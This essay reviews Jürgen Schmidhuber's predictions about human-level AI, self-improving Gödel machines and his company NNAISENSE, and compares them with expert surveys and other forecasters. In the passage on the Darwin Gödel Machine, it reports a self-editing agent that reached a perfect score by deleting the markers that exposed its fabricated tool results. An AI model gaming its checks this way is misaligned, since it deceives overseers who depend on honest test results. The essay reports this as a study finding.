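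AI then developed in a different order. Language models were writing essays and code before any robot could handle objects as well as a crow or a monkey. By late 2026, AI was solving famous mathematical problems, but, as Schmidhuber himself points out, no robot could do a plumber's job.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they are probably intricate and hard to copy, while abstract reasoning is recent and may be comparatively easy. Moravec's conclusion has held up much better. LLMs also had a shortcut unavailable to evolution, since they could learn from an enormous stock of human writing.

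Schmidhuber was wrong about the order of events. He expected animal-level AI, with crows and monkeys as his examples, to come before human-level AI, but no such stage came first. His 2017 estimate that monkey-level AI was "another few years" away was also wrong, if that level includes a monkey's ability to use its hands. One could say in his defence that AI agents now plan, reason and break problems into solvable parts, which is how he defined animal-level AI in 2016.

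His recent work concentrates on the missing part, physical AI. When he joined Sakana AI as an adviser, he said that the future of intelligence is "not just language" but physical AI powered by world models. A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what an action will do, so that a robot can try out a plan before moving. Sakana AI hopes to use such models in Japanese manufacturing. One of its founders, Llion Jones, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, which displaced Schmidhuber's own design.

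### Runaway self-improvement

In his 2006 paper, Schmidhuber only asked whether practical variants of Gödel machines would start a "runaway evolution" of self-improving superminds in about 2030. He was more definite in June 2017, when he told the United Nations summit that AIs would learn to improve their own learning algorithm "in the near future", according to TelecomTV.

A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, what it knows about its environment, and a goal in the form of a number to maximise, called utility. One part of the program searches through possible proofs. It rewrites the program only when it has proved that

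expected utility if it switches now > expected utility if it keeps searching

A proof that switching to a rewrite is better than continuing the search also shows that it isn't worth waiting for another one, because continuing the search leaves open any rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls such rewrites globally optimal, though this guarantee depends on the axioms being correct.

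Nobody can supply the proof for a modern AI system. It would have to show how a network with billions of connection strengths will behave in a world that no set of axioms describes well. Even when a proof exists, the search may take far too long to find it, and because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may have no proof.

Practical systems therefore test changes instead of proving that they will help. Sakana AI and researchers at the University of British Columbia built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, tries each version on programming tasks and keeps the promising ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu, Lu et al., 2025) reports that the agent's success rate on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50% while the underlying language model stayed the same.

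Tests are easier to game than proofs. In one experiment, the researchers asked the agent to stop making up results for tools it hadn't used, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed the made-up results.

Despite its name, this system is closer to Schmidhuber's 1994 method than to the Gödel machine. That method lets a program change itself without first proving that the change will help. The program periodically checks whether reward has come in faster since each change than before it, and undoes the change if not.

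The evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview covered by The News International that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in recent gains.

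*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a sharper change at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's records, its base models' error in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. An outside observer should see this pattern if AI is improving itself, but better ideas from human researchers would produce the same curve.

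Schmidhuber's 2026 note counts self-improvement as "full" only if the hardware improves itself too. By that standard, full self-improvement has hardly begun, and a runaway by 2030 looks unlikely because a new chip factory alone takes years to build. But software running on existing chips can still improve a great deal. It is too early to answer his 2006 question, and neither answer would prove him wrong, because he only asked it as a question.

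### NNAISENSE

Schmidhuber also tried to make his forecast come true. In 2014 he and four colleagues founded NNAISENSE in Lugano to build the first practical general-purpose AI. Two years later he told InfoQ that they could achieve "the big practical breakthrough that will change everything".

The company supported itself with industrial work. It worked with Audi to teach a model car to park, and with the automation firm Festo on a soft robotic hand. In 2017 it also won a competition to make a simulated skeleton run. Its first main investor was Alma Mundi Ventures, which invests between $500,000 and $5 million per company, according to Startupticker's *Alma Mundi Ventures invests in AI startup Nnaisense*. Samsung's venture arm led the next round, joined by the energy company Repsol and the glassmaker Schott. In the announcement of that round, NNAISENSE promised better inspection, modelling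 and control of industrial processes.

NNAISENSE's goal narrowed over time. An early profile, DataCareer's *NNAISENSE*, gives the company's "ultimate goal" as selling general-purpose AIs. A later one, The Org's *NNAISENSE*, says the company was formed for industrial process control and doesn't mention general-purpose AI as an aim.

In October 2025 the German asset manager ACATIS, a partner for more than ten years, bought all of NNAISENSE. ACATIS also got exclusive rights to NNAISENSE's Large Investing Model, which generates possible market scenarios and builds on work by Alex Graves, Schmidhuber's former student who developed CTC (ACATIS, 2025). NNAISENSE still does research in Lugano, but its main task is now to help ACATIS choose investments.

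NNAISENSE never had the money to compete with the companies that built LLMs. A Spanish government database, startups.one.gob.es, estimates its revenue at $3.8 million a year from 2019 to 2021, and The Org lists between 11 and 50 employees. OpenAI started in 2015 with $1 billion in pledges and received another $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is more than 26 times NNAISENSE's estimated annual revenue.

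NNAISENSE's small budget doesn't fully explain the outcome, since investors funded companies that had shown results, and NNAISENSE had no result comparable to OpenAI's early language models. But the budget shows a weakness in Schmidhuber's plan. He expected computing to become cheap enough for a small team with the right algorithm, but the breakthrough came from companies willing to pay for enormous amounts of it while it was still expensive. One of them was DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, the year he founded NNAISENSE. Two of DeepMind's first four members came from his institute.

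## How do his dates compare with other forecasts?

Schmidhuber has never said how many years he means by a "few decades". If we interpret it as 20 to 40 years, his prediction in about 2010 was for 2030 to 2050, and his prediction in 2017 was for 2037 to 2057.

On that reading, his forecast moved seven years later in seven years. Someone who keeps doing this never has to admit a mistake. But any year from 2037 to 2050 fits both ranges, so he may have repeated himself without changing his mind. The Guardian's 2050 fits both too, though it is the last year in the first range. He hasn't pushed back his fixed dates either. His date for the Omega point, 2040, was 37 years away when he first gave it in 2003 and is 14 years away now.

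### Earlier than most in 2006, average by 2013

Schmidhuber recalls that many of his colleagues in the 1970s expected smarter-than-human AI to take far longer than his lifetime, but a poll from the time suggests otherwise. In about 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in or near the field when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 60% of the recorded answers, reprinted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), were 50 years or less, which meant 2022 at the latest, when Schmidhuber turned 59. His mother and fellow students may well have been more sceptical than people in the field.

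By 2006, Schmidhuber's forecast stood out as early. Around the time he published his argument for 2040, 123 participants at a Dartmouth College conference for AI's 50th anniversary voted on how soon machines could simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never, so only 18% expected this by 2056.

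Some of that scepticism came from how demanding the question was. In another vote the same day, 49% thought that within 50 years people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought with a machine.

Six years later, Schmidhuber's dates were in line with other forecasts. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of 549 people, 170 replied, and their median answer was 2040. The sample leaned towards believers in general AI, since 72 of the replies came from people at conferences on the subject that Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised. But the 29 who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave a median of 2050, also within Schmidhuber's range.

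Schmidhuber thought a rapid jump from human-level to superhuman AI was much more likely than the survey respondents did. In 2011, he called the probability of such a jump within hours or days "high". The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

### What later surveys found

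In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues set a harder test by asking when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the question in 2022 and 2023 and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar survey that another group ran in 2019.

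| Asked in | Who answered | What AI must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI and machine learning researchers | Every or almost every task people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
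| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

In 2017, Schmidhuber's forecast was somewhat earlier than his peers'. The middle of his range was 2047, while the researchers' 2016 forecast was 2061. Their 2023 forecast, made after the release of ChatGPT, was also 2047.

The gap in 2017 between Schmidhuber and the surveyed researchers was small compared with the disagreements among the researchers. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected such AI in 30 years on average, which was close to Schmidhuber's forecast, while those with a first degree from North America expected it in 74.

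The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 122 years for occupations and 45 for tasks, although the two should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. In 2023 the dates were still 69 years apart, at 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks.

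The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers in 2023 had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and their answers came out at 17 years, or 2040. The other half had to give the chance for fixed years, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, and their answers came out at 34 years, or 2057. The span between those dates covers nearly all of Schmidhuber's range, so a survey can show that he was roughly in line with his field, but not that he was five years early or late.

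Schmidhuber told the United Nations summit in 2017 that superhuman AI would follow human-level AI "very soon". The researchers thought such a rapid takeoff was unlikely. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, they gave a median chance of 10% that AI would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of reaching human level.

### Moravec, Kurzweil, Legg and Hinton

Other well-known forecasters had published similar or earlier dates. In *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by about 2040. Schmidhuber first gave that year four years later. Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires holding a conversation that people can't tell from a human's. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set a date of 2045, five years after Schmidhuber's, for the "singularity", when machine intelligence vastly exceeds all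 human intelligence.

Shane Legg is the best comparison because he took his doctorate at IDSIA before co-founding DeepMind and answered questions from the same LessWrong interviewer in 2011. Asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, Legg gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His forecast was more optimistic than Schmidhuber's and much more precise, and in 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028.

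Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told The New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. Until then, Schmidhuber had expected such AI sooner than Hinton did.

### Is he now one of the cautious ones?

By late 2026, many people who follow AI closely expected superhuman AI sooner than Schmidhuber did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35–65% chance in November that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress is running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Less than three months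 earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. Their forecasts can change quickly, and could change back.

In December 2024, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI was 2031. The question is closer to Schmidhuber's recent interests than most such questions, because the system must also be able to assemble a model car.

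Broader panels give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. Participants estimated when most of the panel would agree that AI outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it does. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, expected it in 2047.

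Those dates look almost identical to Schmidhuber's, but they leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. With that included, the experts' overall estimate reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics.

The broader panels probably underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared numerical forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. A proof made with AI settled one of the Millennium Prize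 problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 28 years before that date.

Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. The large error about mathematics also doesn't imply an equally large one about all human work, since AI still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

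Schmidhuber's "by about 2050" is therefore now later than many people in the field predict, and close to the dates of the broader panels. This is because others have moved their dates earlier, not because he has become more cautious.

### The eye-rolling

In a New York Times profile, *When A.I. Matures, It May Call Jürgen Schmidhuber ‘Dad’*, Markoff (2016) reported that some of Schmidhuber's peers rolled their eyes at his vision that self-aware or "conscious machines" were just around the corner. Markoff contrasted people who see AI as an engineering discipline with those who see it as the creation of a new superintelligent species, and placed Schmidhuber firmly in the second group, "the god camp".

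Readers had reacted similarly in 2011. In the comments on *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, one reader admitted to using the word "Schmidhubristic" in conversation with other AI people, and thought Schmidhuber would be taken more seriously if he made fewer such claims. When someone criticized Schmidhuber's mathematics, another reader replied that Schmidhuber knew its limits perfectly well and just liked to present his research "in its sexiest light".

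Schmidhuber told Markoff that he wanted to build something smarter than himself, which would build something smarter still. People at the top of the AI industry now take this possibility seriously enough to want ways to slow it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing this research.

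But Markoff's passage was about consciousness, and nothing has proved the sceptics wrong about that. Researchers still have no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious. If "just around the corner" was a fair paraphrase, the prediction was too early, since ten years have passed.

### Do researchers expect success within their own careers?

The best argument against forecasts like Schmidhuber's also came up in the 2011 discussion. A reader recalled a survey at a conference on general AI in which the predicted dates peaked within the next few decades, the span of the respondents' own careers, and then fell off sharply. The reader suggested that researchers assume a technique takes a few decades to develop, and that the techniques they know about are the only ones that will ever exist. They conclude that either one of those techniques will succeed within a few decades or AI won't arrive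 for a very long time.

The first step is reasonable, but the second is not, because somebody may invent a better technique later. Researchers who reason this way will put too much probability on the near future and too little on the more distant one.

Another reader objected that Legg and Schmidhuber didn't seem to be strongly affected, and that people generally expected AI sooner the more they studied the research. That could also be because people who already expect AI soon may be more likely to study it. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions* makes the related point that people are more likely to announce a date if they think it is close. Published forecasts would then cluster in the near future even if every forecaster were honest and careful.

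Forecasters outside the field can also be wrong, however. A third reader in the 2011 discussion put the 50% date at 2150 and suggested that a program whose artificial pictures of Manhattan streets could fool people would be a "huge milestone", though it seemed "impossibly distant" at the time. Image generators could do this little more than a decade later.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for such patterns in 95 dated predictions made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range, and then tested two popular theories.

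Schmidhuber fits the theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, so that it might arrive in time to save them. He wrote in 2006 that he perhaps shouldn't expect to live long past 2040. But the theory failed as a general rule. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

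The other theory is that people always predict AI about 20 years ahead, which is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. There was some support for this, as 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts did no better than other people, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Schmidhuber appears in the data at least twice, and the misreading put him in both the expert and non-expert groups.

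When the predictions are grouped by profession instead, 54% of those by researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. This fits the career argument, but it would also happen if people choose to work on general AI because they already think it is close.

Schmidhuber's dates fit the career argument badly. The dates he gave in 2003, 2006 and 2017 were 33 to 37 years away, and he will be 77 in 2040. His hopes for NNAISENSE fit the argument much better, because he thought his own company could make the decisive breakthrough.

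### Scoring a forecast without probabilities

Legg's forecast can be scored in a way that Schmidhuber's can't. A common method, the Brier score, gives a forecaster a penalty of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Legg's 90% by 2050 will cost him 0.01 if he is right and 0.81 if he is wrong. His 50% by 2028 will cost him 0.25 either way.

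Schmidhuber said he would be "very surprised" if AIs smarter than people didn't arrive within a few decades. If they don't, his Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.64 for a forecast of 80% and 0.98 for one of 99%. Readers can't tell which he meant, so they can't check whether he was as confident as he should have been. His Omega point prediction is even harder to check, and Armstrong and Sotala use it as an example of a prediction that readers have to interpret for themselves.

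He also gets no credit for timing within his range, because "within a few decades" would be equally true if superhuman AI arrived in 2027 or in 2056. Legg's forecast of a 50% chance by 2028 would have been far more useful to anyone preparing for the earlier date.

Schmidhuber's forecast is vague, but it could still prove right where a clearer one proves wrong. If superhuman AI arrives by 2050, he will have been right, and the 82% at Dartmouth who expected it to take more than 50 years or never happen will have been wrong.
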